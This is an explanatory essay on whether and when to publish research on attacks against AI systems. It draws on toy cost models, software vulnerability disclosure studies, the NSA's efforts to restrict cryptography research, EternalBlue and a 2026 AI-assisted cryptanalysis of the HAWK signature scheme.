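The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attack causes 1 unit of harm a week once attackers know it. Each week they have a 2% chance of finding it themselves. The developer needs 4 weeks to fix the flaw after learning of it, and the fix protects everyone. The calculation covers 52 weeks.

If the researchers publish immediately, attackers have the method for the 4 weeks before the fix, which causes 4 units of harm. If the researchers report the method privately and publish after 4 weeks, harm occurs only if attackers find it during the embargo. The chance that attackers know the method is 2% in the first week and rises to about 4%, 6% and 8% in the next three, so the expected harm is about 0.2 units.

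If the researchers tell nobody, the chance that attackers know the method rises to about 65% by the end of the year. Adding up the weekly chances gives about 20 expected weeks of exposure. The comparison changes if no fix is possible, because publishing after the embargo then exposes everyone for the remaining 48 weeks, while the expected exposure under silence is still about 20 weeks.

| What the researchers do | Cost if a fix takes 4 weeks | Cost if no fix is possible |
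|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 4 | 52 |
| Report privately, publish after 4 weeks | 0.2 | 48 |
| Report privately, never publish | 0.2 | 20 |
| Tell nobody | 20 | 20 |

When a fix exists, nearly all the benefit comes from the private report. The loss is about 0.2 units whether or not a paper follows. The case for publishing must therefore depend on benefits that the table leaves out.

### What the paper adds

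Publication can warn other developers. Suppose a second company's model has the same flaw and its users would suffer the same harm, but the researchers don't know this. Without a paper, those users face an expected harm of about 20 units. If the company learns of the flaw from a paper in week 4 and fixes it by week 8, the expected harm is about 4.2. A private warning would have cut it to 0.2, but researchers can only send one if they know who is exposed. Publication is therefore most valuable when they don't know, which will often be the case for an attack that works on many models.

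Publishing a paper also lets other people check its results, as with the unreliable jailbreak judges, and use them to build better defenses. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) leaves the private targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw records out of its public release. This avoids exposing flaws still under disclosure but makes it harder for other researchers to rerun the tests. The value of checking and of better defenses is hard to quantify.

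The prospect of publication may also make the company act, as in Arora, Telang and Xu's model. The table is based on the company always responding to a private report. If companies ignored one private report in ten unless they faced a deadline, the average loss from reporting without publishing would rise from 0.2 units to about 2.2.

But a fixed deadline is dangerous if the flaw may have no fix. If one attack in ten were impossible to fix, always publishing after 4 weeks would cause about 5 units of harm on average, compared with 2.2 for telling the company and never publishing. The averages are the same if every attack has a fix but a tenth of users never install it, as could happen with an open-weight model. Researchers could promise to publish only after a fix, but then a company could avoid embarrassment by never fixing the flaw.

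### One optimist is enough

The calculation so far assumes that one team decides whether to publish. If several teams have found the same attack, any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too many releases even if every team wants only the common good, because each team estimates the benefit separately and the most optimistic team publishes.

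If each of N independent teams has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful release is beneficial, the probability that at least one will publish is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one example, the true value of the release is −1 and the teams' errors have a standard deviation of 1, so a single team publishes wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one team publishes is about 50% with four teams and above 80% with ten.

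This limits what a rule for defense-funded research could achieve. If the rule stopped one of the four teams from publishing, the chance of a wrongful release would fall only from about 50% to 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which teams in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, or defer to an existing institution or a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each could choose to publish only if a majority of the others would probably agree. Each could also demand stronger evidence by asking what the release would be worth if every other team had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a team should publish only if its estimate of the release's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two teams, or 1 when there are four.

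Bostrom and colleagues draw an objection to their own argument from the history of science and politics. Dissenters have often been right, and officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have voted to keep them secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer their own objection by suggesting that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. Modern scientists may no longer be so deferential, because they are rewarded for originality and being first. This seems true of AI security, where a new attack can establish a researcher's career.

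The model also assumes that the teams' errors are independent. Researchers who attend the same conferences may all make the same mistake, which weakens the effect of having more teams but also makes a majority vote less reliable.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block a release. If a university office, a program manager and a security reviewer can each veto a paper, the most pessimistic of them decides, and too little gets published. A single board that decides by majority would avoid both over-publication and under-publication, provided that every team that has the attack accepted its decisions.

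### When the sponsor wants the flaw to last

Moore, Friedman and Procaccia's *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models a game in which countries choose between sharing information about a flaw to protect themselves and keeping it to use against others. Their companion paper, *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, describes the potential conflict of interest in making the same people responsible for breaking into foreign systems and securing their own country's.

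To include this value in the illustrative example, suppose the rival and civilians at home use the same model, so one fix protects both. If the agency reports the flaw, it can use it for only 4 more weeks. Staying silent lets the agency use it for 48 weeks longer but adds about 20 units of civilian harm. Silence is therefore worthwhile if the attack is worth more than about 0.42 units a week to the agency. If the agency gives civilian harm only a quarter of its weight, the threshold falls to about 0.1. The agency may then keep a flaw secret that the public would want fixed, as agencies have sometimes done with software.

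The conflict is smaller in other cases. If no fix is possible, publication does more harm than silence, so the agency and the public both have an interest in silence. If only the rival's military uses the system, publication protects few civilians and mostly helps the rival make repairs. The agency's interest therefore distorts the decision most when the flaw is fixable and the rival and civilians both use the system, as they do with many commercial and open-weight models.

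An agency also has military reasons to prefer a fix. Bostrom suggests that the United States might refrain from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons because its own heavy reliance on electronics would make such weapons more useful to its enemies. Similarly, the more a country's forces and economy rely on AI, the more it could lose if others rediscover a general attack on AI.

### Missing measurements

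These models can show which facts matter, but without measured inputs they cannot show whether a particular paper should be published. If attackers had a 10% chance of finding the unfixable attack each week instead of 2%, the harm would be about 43 units if the paper were withheld and about 49 if it were published after the embargo. The gap would shrink from 28 units to 6, so a modest gain from checking or better defenses could justify publication. Researchers have estimated rediscovery rates for software flaws, but those rates may not apply to jailbreaks.

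More elaborate models have the same problem. Landolt and colleagues used real data on how quickly users install patches, but their estimates of attackers' and defenders' abilities came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When they varied their estimates, giving defenders early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. The recommended length of that access was less stable, at 84 days when the model included one software flaw and 168 days when it included two. A research group could reasonably use this result to support a head start for defenders, but not to choose its length.

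Some inputs will remain uncertain even with better data. Harm per week depends on what attackers choose to do, and successful attacks may go unnoticed. The military value of an unfixed flaw is even harder for outsiders to check, because an agency that revealed which attack it valued would prompt its rival to look for the flaw.

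## What studies of software flaws measured after disclosure

Software security has decades of records on how fast vendors fix published flaws, what attackers do with them, and how often other people find the same flaws independently. These records are the best available proxies for the quantities in theories of disclosure, although most predate 2018 and all miss some attacks.

### From secrecy to deadlines

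Until the late 1980s, people who found a flaw in a program usually told its maker or a few trusted administrators. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which took reports of flaws and passed them to vendors, so coordinated disclosure began partly as a defense project.

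CERT/CC usually kept a flaw secret until a fix existed and then published few technical details. Researchers complained that vendors ignored reports for months because no customer knew about the problem. Starting in 1993, some of them posted full details, often with working attack code, on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. This practice became known as full disclosure, and its supporters expected the threat of attacks to force vendors to act.

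The compromise was to give vendors a deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC said it would generally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days. Since 2021, when a vendor has met the deadline, Project Zero has usually waited another 30 days before publishing details, to give users time to install the patch.

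### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, two of the economists behind the timing model of disclosure, also tested its main assumption. With Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, they compared how long vendors took to patch flaws from the early 2000s recorded by CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. In the version they published in 2010, disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster.

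A simpler analysis in The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering research, seems to contradict this. It plotted how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went unpatched, and the curves did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. But if researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors repair those first, a raw comparison will make private reporting appear to produce faster repairs than it does. The economists' estimate adjusts for severity, but it cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

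The estimate is also based on vendors of twenty years ago, many of which had no regular schedule for security updates. A company that already fixes every serious report within weeks can speed up less. A patch protects only the people who install it, and these data do not cover installation.

In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, the same group (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) tested how disclosure and patches affect attackers as well as vendors. They used records from honeypots, which are decoy computers that log attempted break-ins, and found that disclosure increased the frequency of attacks. Honeypots record attackers who scan the internet widely but rarely those who pick a single target, so they provide little evidence about spies.

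### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) reported the largest jump in attacks after disclosure. They studied zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly. Nobody can see these attacks at the time because antivirus programs cannot yet recognize them, so Bilge and Dumitras worked backwards. They started with flaws that had since become public, identified the malicious files that used them, and searched the download history of 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to see when those files first appeared.

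"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 computers each, which suggests that they had chosen their targets.

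After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. Attackers also followed the news about flaws they had not used before. Of the flaws that Symantec had linked to malicious files on users' computers, 42% had an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in the field data within 30 days of disclosure.

These figures are strong evidence that attackers read disclosures, but weaker evidence of how much harm disclosure causes. The study counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so part of the jump could come from the change in method. Both counts record attempts, including those against computers that already had the patch. The study also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Some disclosures may have happened because attacks were already spreading, in which case the counts would have risen anyway.

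The method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's own analysts had reported. It could not detect attacks through websites, exploits hidden in documents, or malicious files that change their form with each copy. Highly targeted attacks may not have reached any of the computers in the sample. The true number of attacks before disclosure is therefore higher than the number counted, and the increase after disclosure could be smaller than measured.

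Attackers may also change their timing because they expect disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras describe the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which the attackers sent the same exploit file to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. They may have been rushing to use the exploit before it lost its value. An embargo that leaks, or that ends on a predictable date, could encourage attackers to do the same.

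### When attack code is public

Publishing a flaw is a different decision from publishing code that exploits it, but few studies separate the two. Bilge and Dumitras summarize work by Stefan Frei, who examined three public archives of exploits for flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. Among flaws with a known exploit, 15% had one on the day of disclosure, and 94% of the exploits appeared within 30 days. For these flaws, there was little time when only the description was public. But much of the code in these archives demonstrates a flaw and was never used in a real attack.

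The field data also show that the first attackers did not need public exploit code. Databases recorded when an exploit became public for four of the 18 zero-day flaws, and each time it was within a day of disclosure. By then, attackers had been using their own exploits for 8 to 30 months. The public code may have helped some of the much larger number of attackers who came later.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham made a more direct comparison in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They used alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems to compare flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks across more targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. Much of its effect was therefore to move attacks earlier,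 when fewer defenders were ready.

This evidence supports delaying the release of details more clearly than withholding them forever. Full disclosure does not always include working code, so the comparison cannot isolate the code's effect. Alerts also require a rule that detects the attack, and such rules are easier to write once the details are public.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

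Two studies from 2017 gave different answers, partly because they measured different things. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, drew on rare access to more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, held by a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits. Over half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended. RAND checked which of the remaining flaws outsiders had found and disclosed.

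Outsiders disclosed about 5.8% of the stock in a typical year, 0.9% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. The researchers estimated that exploits survived for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, although a quarter lasted less than 18 months. They found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last, but their sample may have been too small to detect one.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

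The 12.7% figure is a correction. Herr and colleagues originally reported that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year, and that flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) traced the error to duplicate reports for Chrome. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of them, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew the claim about the government, because nobody outside an intelligence agency knows which flaws it would want.

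The corrected figures still differ by a factor of about two, and the 12.7% is not an annual rate. Reward programs for reported bugs send many people to the same few products, often with the same automated tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups building private exploits look for different flaws and use different techniques. Each study's figure is also too low, for a different reason. RAND could not detect cases where a rival found the same flaw and kept quiet, which are the cases that matter most to a defense agency. In the data on reported flaws, a patch removes the flaw, so no one can find it again.

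The earlier worked example gave attackers a 2% chance of rediscovery each week, but RAND's annual rate is equivalent to roughly 0.1% a week. At that rate, staying silent about a flaw that nobody can fix would lead to a loss of about 1.5 units over the year instead of 20, while publishing after four weeks would still lead to a loss of about 48. Low rediscovery strengthens the case for withholding an unfixable attack, but it also strengthens an agency's reasons for keeping a fixable one. Ablon and Bogart note that some readers will draw that conclusion. Others will say that any chance of an adversary finding the flaw is a reason to disclose it.

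Assuming a constant weekly chance of rediscovery is a simplification. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. New tools or sudden interest in a product can lead to several discoveries at once, so a long period without a reported rediscovery is poor evidence that a flaw is safe to keep secret.

### Deadlines when AI finds flaws in bulk

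Recent changes to disclosure rules give earlier warning that a flaw exists but still withhold the technical details. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product are affected and when the 90-day disclosure period ends. It wanted to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, since a fix can take months to reach them. Attackers can also learn from the announcement which product to examine.

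Governments have also set shorter deadlines for private reporting. From September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began letting researchers nominate flaws for its list of those under active attack, according to the disclosure policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

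AI has made all of these arrangements harder to run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of flaws and could also develop ways to exploit them. A 90-day deadline works well when a vendor receives a few serious reports a month. But if a small open-source project received 500 valid reports at once and could repair 10 flaws a week, it would fix about 130 in 90 days, and a strict deadline would make the other 370 public before they were repaired.

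Bulk discovery also makes the 2017 rediscovery rates out of date. Those rates reflect people with different skills searching different parts of the code. If thousands of people run the same few AI models on the same programs, they will probably find many of the same flaws. A vendor would then have more flaws to repair and less time to repair each one before an attacker found it.

The public systems for tracking flaws were already under strain. The CVE program, which gives each publicly known flaw a standard identifier, nearly lost its federal contract in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to use the 2027 defense bill to write CISA's responsibility for the program into law. In August, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked how to modernize its National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson,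 Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats were outpacing the usual ways of managing flaws, and proposed four structural changes to the CVE system.

### A federal clearinghouse

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a law firm's summary, says the clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and set priorities for repairs and patch distribution.

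Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) also noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programs. *Policy Pulse* had similarly complained that the order covers how to benchmark flaws found by machines but not how those flaws reach defenders.

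Finding more flaws is no longer the main difficulty. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that analysts were asking whether the clearinghouse could get flaws fixed. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. That help would be of some use because hundreds of reports are waiting.

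Defense officials have a large role. The members named in the order include the secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. A separate government process decides whether agencies disclose the flaws they discover themselves or keep them secret. Researchers who report a flaw to Gold Eagle would reasonably want to know whether the NSA can use it before the vendor repairs it. Foreign spies would also want a central list of unrepaired flaws, so the lack of data protection rules matters to everyone who contributes.

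### From software to AI models

The finding most likely to hold for AI is that attackers watch what researchers publish and reuse what works, because this doesn't depend on patches. Publicity should also put pressure on a company that runs the model and cares about its reputation, but it will do much less for an open-weight model. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" when it is in a product that the vendor no longer updates, and every flaw in a downloaded model could become immortal in this sense.

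Rediscovery rates for software flaws should not be used as estimates for attacks on AI systems. The flaws in RAND's data took specialists to find, and turning one into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. A jailbreak may need only ordinary language, and millions of people talk to chatbots every day, so others could find a simple one much sooner. Rediscovery rates for attacks that require heavy computation or access to a model's internal workings could be closer to the software figures. Publishing finished jailbreak prompts also removes the delay between a published description and a working exploit.

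The case for a fixed deadline depends most on a discrete patch, which gives the embargo a sensible end date. A developer that trains a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave close variants working, so publication after 90 days could expose a weakness that is only partly repaired.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a new filter to every user at once, an advantage over most software. If the filter stops an attack, the embargo on that attack could be shorter than 90 days. The software industry chose 90 days to allow time to write and distribute a patch, so the period has no particular justification for attacks that a filter can't stop.

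## When defense agencies tried to restrict cryptography research

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is the closest historical parallel to AI security research. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing work that affected both activities at the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department. The agency tried several ways to limit what they published.

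### A letter about export law

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed RSA, a practical system based on the idea. NSF and the Office of Naval Research had jointly funded RSA, which was open work on a technique that the NSA regarded as classified.

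In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, warning that papers at its upcoming cryptography symposium could expose their authors and the society to prosecution under arms-export law. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) records that the IEEE held the symposium, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action.

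A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, but others at the NSA had been considering the same use of export law. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director at almost the same time, spent his first weeks dealing with the controversy. The letter did not stop any papers, but it led universities to consult their lawyers and kept some students from presenting.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

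The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a stronger power by letting the Patent Office forbid inventors to disclose what they have applied to patent, even if the government did not fund the work. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. It gave no reasons, time limit or route of appeal. One federal agency, NSF, had helped fund the research that another wanted to suppress.

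Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. The NSA's research directorate and its staff who protected American communications saw no need for secrecy, since the scrambler used well-known techniques. But the operations directorate, which collects foreign signals, wanted the order, and Inman sided with that directorate. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

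The Invention Secrecy Act is still in force, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 5,915 active secrecy orders at the end of fiscal year 2020. But the act is poorly suited to restricting research on attacking AI systems, because it depends on someone applying for a patent, and a researcher who finds a jailbreak usually writes a paper instead.

### The fight over Adleman's grant

The NSA also tried to influence cryptography research through its funding. In 1977, NSF had agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, on the condition that NSF could ignore any objection that came without reasons. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two researchers talk to the NSA about funding instead.

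According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review whether the work in each proposal should be secret. The dispute reached the front page of the New York Times on August 27, 1980, as Landau notes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The White House eventually decided that both the NSA and the National Science Foundation would fund the field.

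NSF approved Adleman's grant that December on the new condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and NSF took until September 1981 to agree on a replacement.

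Adleman and Rivest could resist because a civilian agency was willing to pay for the same work. Researchers who attack AI systems can similarly turn to NSF and private companies. But a program that NSF runs jointly with DARPA, such as AI Forge, may offer less protection than two agencies with separate budgets and rules.

### A review that authors could ignore

Inman had also tried legislation. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms for violations. The bill had little chance in Congress, and Inman then turned to negotiation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

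The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would return them promptly, explaining any requested changes as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

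By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The review was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council found that the NSA had requested few changes and that there appeared to be no lasting chilling effect on academic research. The NSA even helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application.

The NSA was less satisfied. Wallerstein reports that it feared a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might be published because journals and the agency were reading manuscripts at the same time. A voluntary system does little about such a paper if its authors choose not to submit it.

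The review also had advantages that a similar review of AI security research would lack. Cryptography then had a few dozen active researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. One agency understood the field well enough to review them all. AI researchers in many countries publish far more work on attacks, and they often post it online before submitting it to a journal. A voluntary review could still help a researcher with an unusually dangerous paper, but it would miss many other papers.

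Inman later changed his mind. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying he would have taken more interest in how soon the researchers could make their systems available. The NSA had worried about losing foreign intelligence, but American companies needed encryption. Wallerstein had noted in 1982 that excessive secrecy could harm national security by leaving businesses open to fraud and sabotage.

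### The Corson report

Wallerstein's account is an appendix to the Corson report, the 1982 National Academy of Sciences study that preceded NSDD-189. The study panel, chaired by Dale Corson, concluded that "security through secrecy" would slow American science and eventually weaken the country's security.

The panel did allow for a small gray area between open and classified research. It would limit unclassified university work only if four conditions were met. The technology had to be developing rapidly. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production methods. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, or any friendly country that also had the technology had to control it equally well. For such work, the sponsor would have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but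 the university would keep the right to publish.

A general attack on AI models could meet most of these conditions, with a modern rival in place of the Soviet Union. It would usually fail the last one, because researchers in China and elsewhere publish comparable attacks. The Reagan administration left the gray area out of NSDD-189.

### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The next major dispute involved software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function, a common type of program that export rules did not restrict, into an encryption system, which they did restrict. In 1993 the State Department told Bernstein that he needed an arms-export license to publish the code and the paper describing it, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier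 Foundation, a civil liberties group.

In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and had too few procedural safeguards.

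The ruling never became settled law. The court withdrew it to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its controls on publicly available encryption code. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In 2000, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

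Researchers who publish attack code can therefore make a serious constitutional argument against a licensing rule, but they might not win, because judges might treat a program that breaks into systems differently from one that protects messages. The argument is also weaker for a university whose contract requires the sponsor's approval to publish, because the university accepted that limit in exchange for money.

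### An attack kept secret for sixteen years

The NSA had more success when it persuaded researchers to keep quiet before anyone else knew they had something to publish. In the early 1970s the government asked for a standard way to encrypt unclassified data, and IBM proposed what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA worked with IBM on the design. The key, the secret number that unlocks a message, was cut from 128 bits in an early IBM version to 56, which made it much easier to find by trying every possibility.

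By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered a method now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how those differences affect the encrypted versions. Some patterns appear more often than chance would predict, and the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. The designers arranged DES's internal tables to resist the method, but kept their reasons secret at the NSA's request. The agency did not want other countries to learn a technique that worked against many ciphers.

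Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and presented it in 1990. Their best attack on full DES, published two years later, needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, so it posed little practical threat. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the method for twenty years.

The delay gave American code breakers up to sixteen years to use the method against foreign ciphers that lacked this protection. Outsiders do not know how often it worked. DES users lost little from the secrecy because the cipher already resisted the attack. Designers of other ciphers did not get the same warning, and Biham and Shamir's method broke several published designs, including versions of the Japanese cipher FEAL.

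Secrecy also led critics to suspect that the NSA's unexplained tables in DES contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read messages. The tables actually made DES stronger, but the critics were right to worry about the short key. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Because outsiders could not see the reasons for the design, they could not tell which change strengthened DES and which weakened it.

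A developer could similarly protect an AI model against an attack without revealing the method. This would protect the model's users but leave other developers exposed, and the secrecy would last only until someone rediscovered the attack. Sixteen years of secrecy was possible in a field with a few dozen academics, but it would be a very long time in AI security.

### How agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

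The US government now has a formal procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, as well as civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The NSA provides the secretariat.

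Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they cannot reach consensus, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should hear about the flaw within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year.

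The charter exempts flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly, so the process would rarely affect a university paper. It also allows exceptions for agreements with foreign partners and private suppliers. Critics consider these exceptions a serious loophole because an agency can buy information about a flaw under terms that forbid it to tell the vendor.

Officials defend keeping some flaws secret because disclosure ends their usefulness. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued in 2014 that disclosing a flaw could mean losing intelligence that would help stop a terrorist attack or find even more dangerous flaws that others were using. He also rejected building a large stockpile of undisclosed flaws. The low rediscovery rate that RAND found supports the case for keeping some secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than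 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but critics pointed out that it had not said how long it used them before disclosing them.

### EternalBlue

The critics' best-known example is EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers through a network. Former officials said the NSA had used it for more than five years and gained valuable intelligence from it. After the agency learned that someone might have stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

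In May 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked files so the attackers could demand payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States later blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack used the same tool, among other methods, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The United States attributed that attack to Russia's military.

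Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of the military's Tomahawk missiles. Earlier disclosure would have given users years to install a patch instead of two months. It would not have protected everyone, because many victims had not installed the available patch. The NSA's defenders can also cite five years of intelligence, although the public cannot compare its value with the damage.

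The episode shows that an agency can lose a secret even if nobody else finds the flaw independently, a risk that rediscovery figures leave out. Stolen software may also contain a finished tool, which gives thieves far more than a warning that a flaw exists. The NSA could at least warn Microsoft, which had a fix. If someone stole a collection of attacks on open-weight models, the NSA might not have that option.

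### HAWK and an AI-assisted attack

A cryptographic attack in 2026 was handled much more openly. Its target was HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers had entered it in a public competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for signatures that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates left in the third round.

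Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which greatly shortened the search for a working key. The researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

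The attack reduced the expected work against HAWK-256, a small version meant as a test target, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code could recover a key in under four hours on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). For HAWK-512, one of the versions proposed for real use, the attack lowered the estimate from 2^150 steps to 2^108, still far beyond any attacker's reach.

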